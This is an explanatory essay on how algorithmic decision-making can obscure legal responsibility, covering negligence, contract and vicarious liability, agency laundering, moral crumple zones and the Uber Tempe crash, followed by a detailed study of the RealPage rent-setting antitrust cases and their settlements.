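# Algorithms and the avoidance of legal liability in civilian industries

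## How legal responsibility attaches, and how an algorithm can obstruct it

Companies and public agencies use software to make or shape many decisions about people. Landlords use it to set rents, insurers to refuse claims, welfare offices to cut benefits, employers to screen applicants and airlines to answer customers. The organisation that uses the software is the deployer, and the company that builds or licenses it is the vendor. Legal liability is the obligation to answer for a harm in court, usually by paying compensation. Judges and lawmakers developed the rules of liability with human decisions in mind, where somebody was careless, lied or broke a promise. Those rules can be hard to apply when software makes or shapes the decision, and the deployer may escape liability it would have borne if an employee had made the same decision. Deployers sometimes arrange this deliberately, though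 it also happens by accident.

The public school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system based on pupils' test scores, and dismissed some of them because of their ratings. A teacher who thought her score was wrong had no practical way to check it. As Rubel, Castro and Pham explain in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, every score depends on the others, so recalculating one means recalculating them all, at great cost. When the teachers' union sued, the district replied that EVAAS reliably measured student progress, which did not explain why any particular teacher had lost her job. A pupil's progress is also not the same as the teacher's contribution to it, and the American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores.

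### What a plaintiff has to prove

Courts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia share a common-law inheritance, so a harmed person has roughly the same legal routes to compensation in each country. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026 by an expert group called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, surveys how those routes apply to AI. The statement does not bind any court, and it leaves out deliberate harm. It concludes that contract and negligence will govern most cases and that English law is flexible enough for the rest, according to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

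Negligence is the broadest route to liability. The plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss. A deployer can be careless in choosing, testing or supervising a system, so using an algorithm does not rule out a negligence claim, but it does make the claim harder to prove. The plaintiff has to say what a careful deployer would have done, often without knowing how the software works, and must usually show that the loss would not have happened but for the carelessness. If nobody can reconstruct why a system refused an application, it is hard to show that better testing would have changed the result.

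The Taskforce acknowledged this opacity but thought it no worse than problems courts already handle in other fields. It pointed to the principle of "material contribution", which judges apply in some industrial disease and medical cases. Where several parties have each been careless and have together produced a single harm, the plaintiff may need to show only that one party's carelessness contributed materially to it. Mishcon de Reya cautions that no one yet knows how English courts will treat such claims. The Taskforce also warned that the duty of care could make professionals liable for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have.

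Other wrongs require proof of a state of mind, such as the knowing falsehood in fraud, or of an agreement, such as one between competitors to fix prices. A program has no intentions that a court could recognise, so the plaintiff must look for them among the people around it, in the goal they set, the emails they sent or the sales pitch they heard. Lawsuits over rent-setting software, for instance, depend on whether landlords who may never have spoken to one another agreed on something by using the same product. Under some US discrimination statutes, a plaintiff can succeed without proving intent, because the statutes also forbid practices that fall more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification.

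A plaintiff with a contract has an easier task. She must show a promise, a breach and a loss, and it usually does not matter whether the breach was careless or whether a person or a program committed it. The Taskforce found that AI as the subject matter of a contract "poses no special difficulty". Patients suing insurers over software that predicts how long they will need care have therefore relied on the wording of their policies. But many of the people harmed have no contract with the firms they would need to sue. A rejected job applicant, for example, has no contract with the employer or its software supplier. Firms also use contracts to shift losses among themselves. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes companies that build applications on other companies' models as a "squeezed middle", because they must bear any risk that they cannot disclaim to their customers or pass to the model's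 supplier.

An employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even when the employer itself did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and replacing staff with software makes the most difference here. The Taskforce reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it. If a clerk carelessly mishandles a customer's file, the company is liable, and the customer need not prove that management was at fault. If a program makes the same mistake, the customer must show that a person was at fault in choosing it, setting it up or using it. Employers remain vicariously liable in the ordinary way for an employee's wrongful use of AI, as another law firm's summary, Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, explains. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, an article in the Osgoode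 Hall Law Journal, proposes extending the doctrine to machines. Legislators are weighing related rules for AI agents, systems that take actions such as buying or messaging with little step-by-step direction.

Some duties stay with their holder even when the holder hires someone else to carry them out. English law places such non-delegable duties on employers, who must provide a safe system of work, and on hospitals, which must treat their patients safely. The Taskforce concluded that the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm that the duty guards against, even if allowing the use of AI was not careless. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that a hospital that bought a faulty tool must therefore compensate the patient itself, though it may afterwards seek a contribution from the developer. The patient does not need to sue the vendor. However, courts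 recognise few such duties, and a landlord's dealings with a prospective tenant are not obviously among them.

Finally, product liability applies mainly to the maker of a defective product. It is a form of strict liability, so the plaintiff must prove the defect and the harm but not carelessness or intent. Whether software counts as a product has long been uncertain. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*, a page on a lawyers' directory, cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida treated an AI app as a product, and notes that the European Union extended its product liability rules to software in 2024. But product liability traditionally compensates injury and property damage, so it will usually be of little help to someone whose loss is purely financial, such as a person who paid too much rent or lost a benefit.

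Secrecy makes liability harder to establish by any of these routes. In the United States a defendant can respond to a lawsuit with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early. When deciding the motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. A plaintiff must normally survive that motion before she can demand many internal documents, so she has to describe the wrong in some detail before she can see the code, the settings or the correspondence between deployer and vendor. Even then, the vendor may resist disclosure by claiming that its code is a trade secret. Each person's loss may also be too small to justify hiring experts, which is one reason so many of these disputes are class actions, single lawsuits on behalf of many people with the same complaint.

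### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham call what happened to the Houston teacher agency laundering, which these doctrines have no name for. It means obscuring one's own responsibility by letting a process or a machine appear to have made the decision. The term is an analogy with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illicit cash with the takings of an honest business to hide where it came from.

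Their central example involves no computer. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subfield, the fictional "phlogiston studies", and has the authority to do so alone. To avoid the anger of the phlogiston scholars, the chair appoints a committee of people who already want the subfield gone. When the scholars complain, the chair replies that the committee decided. In the general form of the definition, someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

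1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. They see to it that another person, body or process plays a causal part in that area.
3. They credit that other party, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality, relevance or reliability.
4. By doing so they hide how far they themselves caused what happened.
5. As a result they fail to give an adequate account of events for which they are responsible.

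The fifth condition matters most, as a variation on the story shows. A "Democratic Chair" also wants phlogiston studies gone and also expects any committee to abolish it, but appoints one out of a real commitment to shared governance. The outcome is the same, but this chair has only one action to explain, the decision to let a committee settle the matter, and everyone can see that decision. Likewise, whether delegating to software is wrong depends on whether the deployer still gives its own reasons for what it did.

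The test can give different results for similar cases. Uber's app has nudged drivers to keep working by reminding them how close they are to an earnings goal. Rubel, Castro and Pham do not count this as laundering, because the company has openly described it as an incentive. The app has also told drivers to expect surge pricing, the higher fares Uber charges when demand exceeds supply, at particular times. Drivers who respond add to the supply and so help to end the surge. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel, Castro and Pham count this as laundering, because Uber built the pricing system and sent the prompts.

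Courts can also launder responsibility through an algorithm, or avoid doing so. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), a trial judge had consulted COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed this because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence, and it barred judges from relying on the score alone. If the judge had written only that he agreed with the score, Rubel, Castro and Pham would have called it laundering. Their point applies to any office where an employee clicks "approve". A human sign-off on a machine's output restores responsibility only if the person examined the matter and can give reasons.

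Agency laundering is a moral idea, and no court awards damages for it. On this account, merely blaming the computer after the fact is an ordinary denial, not agency laundering.

### Gaps, crumple zones, sinks and many hands

Several other terms in this literature describe a missing culprit. Writers sometimes use them interchangeably, but they differ in whether anyone is actually responsible and in who is blamed.

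Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict how the machines will behave, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for the results. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. One of his examples is an AI toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Rubel, Castro and Pham reply that somebody also decided to sell the toy, perhaps without testing whether it could knock over a toddler, and that person can be asked why. They leave open whether true gaps exist, but warn that a manufacturer who invokes one may be laundering its responsibility. Their objection is especially strong for office software, because a deployer may be unable to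 predict any single output and still know that some fraction of the outputs will be wrong.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system over which they had limited control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. All the blame then falls on the wrong person or on too few people. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces this pattern through the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, then discusses a death in Tempe, Arizona.

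On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The board found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It listed among the contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators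 and lack of adequate measures against the complacency that automation causes. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision the "last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Uber did reportedly settle a civil lawsuit with the victim's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

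The case fits the concept imperfectly, because Vasquez had a brake pedal and a duty to use it, and the investigators thought she bore some blame. But Elish cites decades of research showing that people are bad at watching an automatic system for long stretches and then suddenly taking over, and Uber gave that job to one person.

An organisation's structure can create an accountability sink, which Dan Davies, a former banking regulator who wrote *The Unaccountability Machine*, defined in a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". Davies argues that sinks can be useful, because no modern economy could run if an individual had to take every decision personally, and people want a judge to follow written rules instead of private prejudice. The task is to tell necessary systems from those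 that serve to avoid responsibility. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes one criterion from the book, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that measure, a call-centre worker who can only read out what is on the screen is part of the sink. Davies is most concerned that those at the top no longer hear from the people their decisions affect.

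Responsibility can also go missing through "many hands", without anyone trying to hide. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the phrase to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper and colleagues, sets out the four levels at which she saw the problem: no one person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware adds faults of its own. Machine learning involves still more people, because one group may choose the data, another may train the model, and a deployer elsewhere may adapt it to a purpose its makers never considered. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that engineers can address. Nissenbaum listed three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and letting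 firms own software without being liable for it, typically through terms that users click to accept.

### Design, side effect and mistake

A person who receives a wrongful refusal letter cannot tell from it which of three things happened. The deployer may have chosen the system so that nobody would have to answer for its decisions, which Rubel, Castro and Pham would count as laundering in advance. It may have bought the system to save time or money, found that complaints now had no effect, and been content to leave things that way. Or the software may have made an error that benefited nobody, and the deployer may have fixed it on finding out.

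Rubel, Castro and Pham apply the five-part definition of laundering to Facebook, whose automated advertising tools in 2017 let reporters from the news organisation ProPublica aim an advertisement at users in anti-Semitic categories. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. They believe her but still find laundering, because Facebook had automated the process partly to save the labour of monitoring it and then pointed to the algorithm when it went wrong. Whether Facebook knew of the danger or was merely negligent makes no difference to their finding, but it can make a great difference in court, where knowledge may turn carelessness into fraud and open the way to punitive damages.

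The best evidence is usually documents from before the purchase, which can show what the deployer hoped to gain, and the deployer's conduct after the first credible complaints, which can show whether it was content with the errors. Mistakes that nearly all favour the deployer are suspicious but prove little by themselves, since software built to cut costs will tend to err in that direction even if nobody planned it.

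### What escaping liability does to precautions

Avoiding liability changes a deployer's incentives in the same way whether it happens by design or by accident. Suppose a firm can spend $30,000 on a precaution, such as a proper human check of refusals, that cuts the chance of a $1 million harm from 10% to 5%. The expected harm (chance times size) falls by $50,000, so a firm that always pays for the harm it causes will buy the precaution. If courts hold the firm liable only 40% of the time, because victims cannot find the right defendant or prove the cause, the precaution saves the firm only $20,000, and it will not spend the $30,000.

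| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 10% | 5% |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Firm's expected cost if always liable | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Firm's expected cost if liable 40% of the time | $40,000 | $50,000 |

Under certain liability the firm's best choice costs it $80,000, and under patchy liability $40,000. It would therefore pay up to $40,000 for any arrangement that lowered its chance of liability that far. Its victims would face twice the risk and could expect to bear $60,000 of uncompensated losses. The precaution saves the firm money once the chance of liability exceeds 60%. A court could also restore the original incentive by awarding two and a half times the damages in successful cases. Real firms do not know these probabilities so exactly, and they also worry about regulators and their reputations. Courts can also err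 by making a deployer pay for harms its software did not cause, which may lead it to give up a system that helps people on balance.

### Questions to ask of every case

Five questions follow for any particular system.

1. Who chose the system, and who set its goal? These are human decisions even when every later step is automatic, and they are where carelessness or intent is most likely to lie.
2. Who could override it? A person with the authority, time and information to change an outcome can answer for it, while one who lacked them may be a crumple zone.
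3. What did the deployer tell the people affected? They cannot contest a decision if they do not know that software made it or what it relied on.
4. Whom could they sue, and by which route? The answer depends on whether they had a contract, whether the deployer held a duty that it could not hand over, and whether a vendor stood in between.
5. What evidence is there of intent? Contracts, internal messages and the response to early complaints count for more than the fact that the deployer benefited.

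## Rent-setting software: the RealPage cases

RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, sells programs that recommend what landlords should charge for each apartment. By its own estimate it has at least 80% of the US market for this kind of software, which the industry calls revenue management. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that RealPage was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts thought could work like a cartel, and dozens of tenants sued. The Department of Justice and a group of states also sued in August 2024. In January 2025 they added six large property companies as defendants, including Greystar, the country's largest landlord.

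A renter who paid too much because landlords had stopped competing has no claim for breach of contract, since she got the apartment at the price she signed for. She has to show that the landlords and their vendor broke antitrust law, which requires proof of an agreement among them.

Most of what the public knows about the software comes from the Department of Justice's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint draws on internal documents and testimony, but the government's lawyers chose the quotations, and RealPage settled before they could be tested at trial.

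### From lease records to a daily rent

RealPage has three rent-setting products: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO). YieldStar and AIRM share much of their code and ran on pooled data. LRO relies mainly on the information each landlord enters about its competitors.

Landlords who used YieldStar or AIRM agreed to send RealPage their private records every night. These included the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length of each lease, the number of people who had visited or applied, and when apartments would become vacant. A competitor browsing listings would see only the asking rents for vacant apartments, and nothing about renewals. RealPage collected similar records through its other products, such as a program for managing leases and rent payments. In all, it had data on more than 16 million apartments, though YieldStar and AIRM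 priced only about 3 million. Its staff also made over 50,000 calls a month to landlords to ask about rents, discounts and occupancy.

Three or four times a year RealPage retrained AIRM's forecasting models on the pooled records. Every night the software then worked out a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building:

1. It picked a set of peer buildings, usually nearby ones with similar layouts and rents.
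2. From the leases those buildings had signed, it calculated the lowest and highest rents in the market.
3. It forecast how many leases the landlord would sign and compared that with the landlord's target.
4. It estimated how many tenants the landlord would gain or lose at each price, again using competitors' leases, and recommended a rent.

If competitors' rents rose, the software recommended following them even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance.

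A property manager reviewed the recommendations by 9:30 the next morning. She could accept them all at once, but to reject one or keep the previous day's rent, she had to write a specific business reason for that floor plan. A pricing advisor employed by RealPage read her reasons and, if he disagreed, took the matter to her regional manager. Some landlords had their own staff do the advisor's job, but RealPage first put those employees through a course and a written exam.

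Landlords could also skip the review by using an auto-accept setting, which approved any change within set limits. By default, these were 3% a day and 8% a week, so the rent on a $2,000 apartment could rise by $60 in a day and $160 in a week without anyone looking at it. In internal training, RealPage described its aim as building enough trust that clients would let auto-accept run "with very wide parameters". It also taught advisors to persuade reluctant landlords to turn the feature on with limits of zero, so that they would then only have to decide how far to widen them.

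Once the floor plan had a rent, the software priced each apartment for each possible move-in date and lease length. It set higher rents for leases that would end when many other apartments were due to become vacant, and landlords could choose to have it count competitors' expiring leases too. The adjustment could only raise a price, and it applied even when the manager had rejected the recommended rent. A landlord who overrode the software every day would therefore still have charged prices that depended on its rivals' confidential records.

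Four other features made cuts less likely:

- **The hard floor.** The software never recommended a rent below the market minimum, although it could go above the maximum.
- **Revenue protection.** When demand looked too weak to fill the building to its target, the software lowered the target instead of the rent.
- **Sold-out mode.** Once a floor plan had reached its target, the software recommended the highest rent among competitors, even if some apartments were still empty. Before 2022 it had recommended 95% of the highest rent that the floor plan itself had recently fetched.
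- **The governor.** If the best price for today would bring in more than yesterday's, the software recommended it. If it would bring in less, the software recommended the recent average.

Some landlords objected to the recommended rents. In June 2023 one told RealPage that "something in your model is broken", because the recommendations were barely falling even though it had many vacancies in the busy summer season. RealPage explained that the landlord would make more money by leasing fewer apartments at higher prices.

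### How a program can stand in for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but not high prices themselves. Every landlord in a city may look up competitors' rents and match them, as long as each decides alone. When competitors agree on prices, courts condemn the agreement *per se*, without asking whether it did any harm. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against any benefits, and such cases take longer and cost more.

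A hypothetical example shows why software makes this rule hard to apply. Two landlords, A and B, each own 100 similar apartments, ten of them empty, and charge $2,000 a month. Each is considering cutting the rent to $1,900. The table shows each landlord's monthly income and the number of apartments rented.

| | B stays at $2,000 | B cuts to $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays at $2,000** | A: $180,000 (90 let); B: $180,000 (90 let) | A: $168,000 (84 let); B: $186,200 (98 let) |
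| **A cuts to $1,900** | A: $186,200 (98 let); B: $168,000 (84 let) | A: $176,700 (93 let); B: $176,700 (93 let) |

If A decides alone, it earns more by cutting its rent, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both cut. Tenants pay $100 a month less and six more apartments fill up, while each landlord earns $3,300 less than if both had kept their rents unchanged. The landlords could avoid this loss by agreeing not to cut, but that would be a crime.

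Now suppose both landlords use the same pricing program and send it their records. If the program advised A to cut, the next day's data would lead it to advise B to follow. Either both stay at $2,000 or both cut, and each earns more if both stay. The program can therefore advise each of them not to cut, and they get the result of a price-fixing agreement without communicating with each other.

RealPage's software could have this effect without adding up the landlords' joint profits. If A and B were each other's only peers, the lowest rent in the market would be $2,000, and the hard floor would stop the program from recommending less to either. Real peer groups were larger and could include landlords who set rents by hand, so the floor fell when those landlords cut their rents. This downward pressure would weaken as more of the peers used the software.

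The government therefore based its case on each landlord's agreement with RealPage. It alleged that every user of YieldStar or AIRM had agreed to share confidential data for use in pricing rivals' apartments, and to use the software as RealPage had designed it, which aligned prices. Nobody disputes that landlords signed up, only whether doing so restrained competition. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, alleging that rivals without such data could not compete.

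### The defence and the reply to it

RealPage and the landlords deny wrongdoing, and they have a serious case. *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software* (Rico, 2025) notes that landlords do not have to follow the recommendations, and by RealPage's count they accepted fewer than half. Companies do not conspire merely by buying the same software, such as an accounting program, and each landlord chose RealPage's software for itself. Each also had reason to want it even if no competitor did, since no property manager could re-price hundreds of apartments every night by hand.

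RealPage also argues that its methods helped renters. An empty apartment earns nothing, so a landlord who knows the market price has an incentive to charge it and fill the building. Stephen Weissman, a lawyer for the company, pointed out that rents in signed leases are typically lower than advertised rents, so a landlord who could see only the advertisements might ask too much. Weissman said the company believed that its use of aggregated and anonymised data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects".

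The Department of Justice answered that landlords could in theory refuse RealPage's recommended rents, but that the company had made refusing laborious. Clients who used RealPage's pricing advisors also agreed to change leasing agents' commissions to reward revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue rather than occupancy. One client complained that RealPage had "made it hard to do anything but" accept the recommendations.

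The government has stronger evidence on whether landlords chose the software independently. Before buying it, landlords asked RealPage which nearby buildings already used it. An executive at Willow Bridge, one of the six property companies, thought YieldStar worked better for a building if others nearby used it too, because of the shared data. In a 2021 earnings call, an executive of another landlord welcomed competitors who "all use revenue management" and who "raised rents when they should". The comparison with accounting software fails here, because a company's accounting program doesn't become more useful when its rivals share their books.

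The claim about vacancies is harder to reconcile with the software's design, because software that lowered its occupancy target whenever demand was weak would sometimes leave apartments empty on purpose. The government also argued that landlords could get any legitimate benefit of such software in ways that harmed competition less. For instance, a program can forecast demand from a building's own records and public listings without using other landlords' leases.

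### How often landlords followed the advice, and what it did to rents

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the landlord's final price is within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords nationwide accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. The Department of Justice preferred wider bands. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. On a $2,000 apartment, the three bands allow differences of $20, $50 and $100.

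The wider bands are weaker evidence than they seem. The default limit for automatic changes was 3% a day, and AIRM sometimes capped a recommended increase at 5%. A manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent could therefore be within 5% of the recommendation on many days. The government's better argument was that the prices of individual apartments reflected competitors' data whether or not the manager accepted any recommendation.

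The complaint's evidence on rents is mostly anecdotal. One landlord told RealPage that it had started raising rents within a week of adopting YieldStar, had raised them by more than 25% within eleven months, and had pulled its competitors' rents up too. Without a comparison to similar buildings that did not use the software, nobody can tell how much of that increase would have happened anyway. RealPage told prospective clients that AIRM would let them outperform the market by 2% to 7%, but this was a sales pitch about revenue, which can also grow because fewer apartments stand empty.

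The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim made a more careful attempt. They identified when management companies adopted pricing software and compared their buildings with others in the same markets. Their findings partly support RealPage. Buildings with the software raised rents more in good times but also lowered them more in bad times, as a well-informed competitor would. But where more landlords used the software, rents were higher, including in buildings that did not use it. Using a model of how renters choose between apartments, the economists found that the rents fitted better with the software's users pricing together than with each landlord maximising its own profit. They estimated that pricing together added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment.

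In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers, using a related model, estimated the cost at about $70 a month for each apartment priced by such software, or $3.8 billion in 2023, and considered this conservative. Both figures are model estimates, not observed overcharges, and depend on assumptions about how readily renters move when rents rise. One is nearly three times the other, so the true cost is quite uncertain. The evidence that widespread use of the software raised rents is better than the evidence on how much.

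### What the record shows about intent

The documents leave little doubt that RealPage meant its software to raise rents across the market. Its sales staff told clients that "a rising tide raises all ships". A vice president explained that there was more good in everybody succeeding than in competing in a way that held the industry down, and thought that landlords would "likely move in unison" if enough of them used the product. One client asked why the software was comparing its building with others more than 100 miles away when there were suitable ones within five miles. RealPage replied that without the distant ones, the client's building would already be at the top of its market, and it would be harder for AIRM to recommend an increase.

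Some of the landlords also talked to one another directly, so the case does not rest only on companies that shared a program. The Department of Justice described these exchanges:

- In January 2018 Greystar's director of revenue management gave her counterpart at Willow Bridge, a competitor, Greystar's standard auto-accept settings.
- In September 2020 a director at Camden asked several competitors, including LivCor, what increases they were getting on renewals. Camden then raised its own cap on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains.
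- At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about fifteen minutes telling each other in the group chat that they were raising renewal rents and ending discounts. One from Willow Bridge asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?", and added a smiley face.

There is less evidence that anyone adopted the software *in order to* escape liability. Several people did know about the legal risk. A prospective client told RealPage that using other subscribers' private data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing". In its 2018 training slides for LRO, RealPage told clients that it could not fill in competitors' rents for them, because doing so could count as collusion. Cushman & Wakefield's director of revenue management explained to a property owner that RealPage had anonymised the data in one of its reports because of "the potential pricing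 collusion". This suggests that people in the industry thought exchanging rents directly was risky and pooling them anonymously was safe. It does not show that they chose the software for its legal safety. The evidence fits at least as well with their wanting higher rents and believing they had found a lawful way to get them.

Their conduct after the first reports is also mixed. In late 2022 RealPage began opening its user meetings with a warning not to discuss prices, discounts or strategy, which had been regular topics until then. Some landlords forbade their staff to phone competitors for information but kept using the software. RealPage had also trained landlords to think that the software "is managing your Price", and told leasing agents to quote rents from its price table without showing the table to renters. A landlord who defended a rent by pointing to the software would come close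 to agency laundering, but few landlords needed that excuse because most renters did not know the software existed.

### The federal settlement and its two readings

RealPage and the federal government announced a settlement on November 24, 2025. RealPage paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which RealPage had to follow while they awaited a judge's approval.

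The main restriction is that RealPage may no longer use confidential data from competing landlords when the software calculates a rent. It may still train its forecasting models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. Its existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not distinguish between any areas within the country. There are two exceptions. If a building lacks two years of its own records, the software may use those of a building in another metropolitan area, and RealPage may make limited use of survey data it gathered before September 30, 2024.

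RealPage also had to change the features that discouraged rent cuts. Recommendations may now fall below the old floor by the same percentage as they may exceed the ceiling, and the landlord chooses that percentage. The software may not artificially lower the leasing target, and its sold-out mode may not use competitors' data. Landlords set their own limits for auto-accept, and RealPage may not hinder or reward their decisions on whether to follow a recommendation. It must stop its telephone surveys and keep pricing strategy out of its user meetings.

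A monitor selected by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. Government lawyers may inspect the source code. The whole arrangement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

The law firm Reed Smith considers the settlement a substantial change and advises other makers of pricing software to treat it as a blueprint. There is a good case for that view, because RealPage has given up using pooled, current lease data to calculate rents. That data was central to the product and the main reason landlords preferred it to cheaper rivals.

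According to ProPublica, RealPage said that the same terms formalised changes "already made or planned" and would not disrupt its clients. That may well be true, but RealPage may have planned the changes because of the lawsuit, so the statement does not show that the lawsuit was pointless. The cut-off date for survey data is only five weeks after the government sued.

The stronger reason for doubt is that RealPage can still train one set of models on many landlords' records, as long as the records are a year old, and supply it to all of them. The government had alleged that AIRM aligned rents partly because every client's recommendations came from models with the same learned settings, so competitors reacted to market changes in the same way. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, raised this when the government invited comments (AAI 2026). It asked how the terms would stop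 RealPage from coordinating the exchange of data and setting common pricing rules, and how much competitor data the software could still use to calculate a rent. The monitor's annual reports should show whether landlords' prices have diverged, but they go to the government, and renters may never see them.

### What landlords paid and what states can still seek

The settlement did not affect private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can recover three times her loss. A federal court in Tennessee had combined the renters' class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators into one case. In December 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the main complaint. He found it plausible that the landlords had conspired, because each had handed over its confidential data knowing that competitors were doing the same. But he declined to treat the arrangement as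 illegal per se and said he would apply the rule of reason.

The defendants then began to settle, Greystar for $50 million. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a filing on October 15, 2026 recorded the court's approval of the settlements. The fund is $359,925,000, according to the claims administrator's official website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). Anyone who paid rent between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025 at a property licensed to use RealPage's pricing software is eligible for a share. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

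The fund is small compared with the estimated harm. A RealPage sales representative said in 2023 that the company's pricing software covered about 4.8 million apartments. Divided evenly among them, the fund comes to about $75 per apartment for seven years, before lawyers' fees. White House economists estimated that each renter was overpaying by roughly that much every month. By Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate, $75 would cover three months of overpayment. If either estimate is near the truth, landlords would still have gained financially from using the software.

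A ruling in July 2026 limits state governments' ability to make up the difference. The attorneys general of Washington State, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and the District of Columbia had sued on their residents' behalf. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, the Tennessee judge held that the renters' own settlements barred those claims. The attorneys general may still seek civil fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords. The fines could deter others but will not compensate renters.

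The ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit stayed out of the federal government's deal with RealPage. RealPage argued that the deal had left them nothing to sue over, and in September 2026 the states asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The states have settled with some landlords. Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million. In June 2026 LivCor, which belongs to the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The federal government had settled with Cortland, Greystar and LivCor by the end of 2025, and it reached a deal with Willow Bridge in July 2026.

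The District of Columbia is also suing RealPage and a number of landlords in its own superior court. In June 2026, two landlords agreed to pay $1.4 million and change their pricing practices (Brown 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). In September, two more agreed to pay $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). The judge has cancelled the jury trial date of March 29, 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). A trial could produce the first public verdict on whether RealPage and its customers fixed rents.

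### Hotels, casinos and Yardi

Plaintiffs have had less success against pricing software that does not pool its customers' confidential information. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of inflating room rates by using the same vendor's software. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed the case, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and argued only that each hotel's licence with the vendor restrained trade. The court rejected this argument because the licences left every hotel free to set its own prices, and the guests did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

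In September 2024, a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels. The hotels had started using the software years apart, did not have to follow its recommendations and, by the plaintiffs' own account, had not pooled their private data. The plaintiffs appealed.

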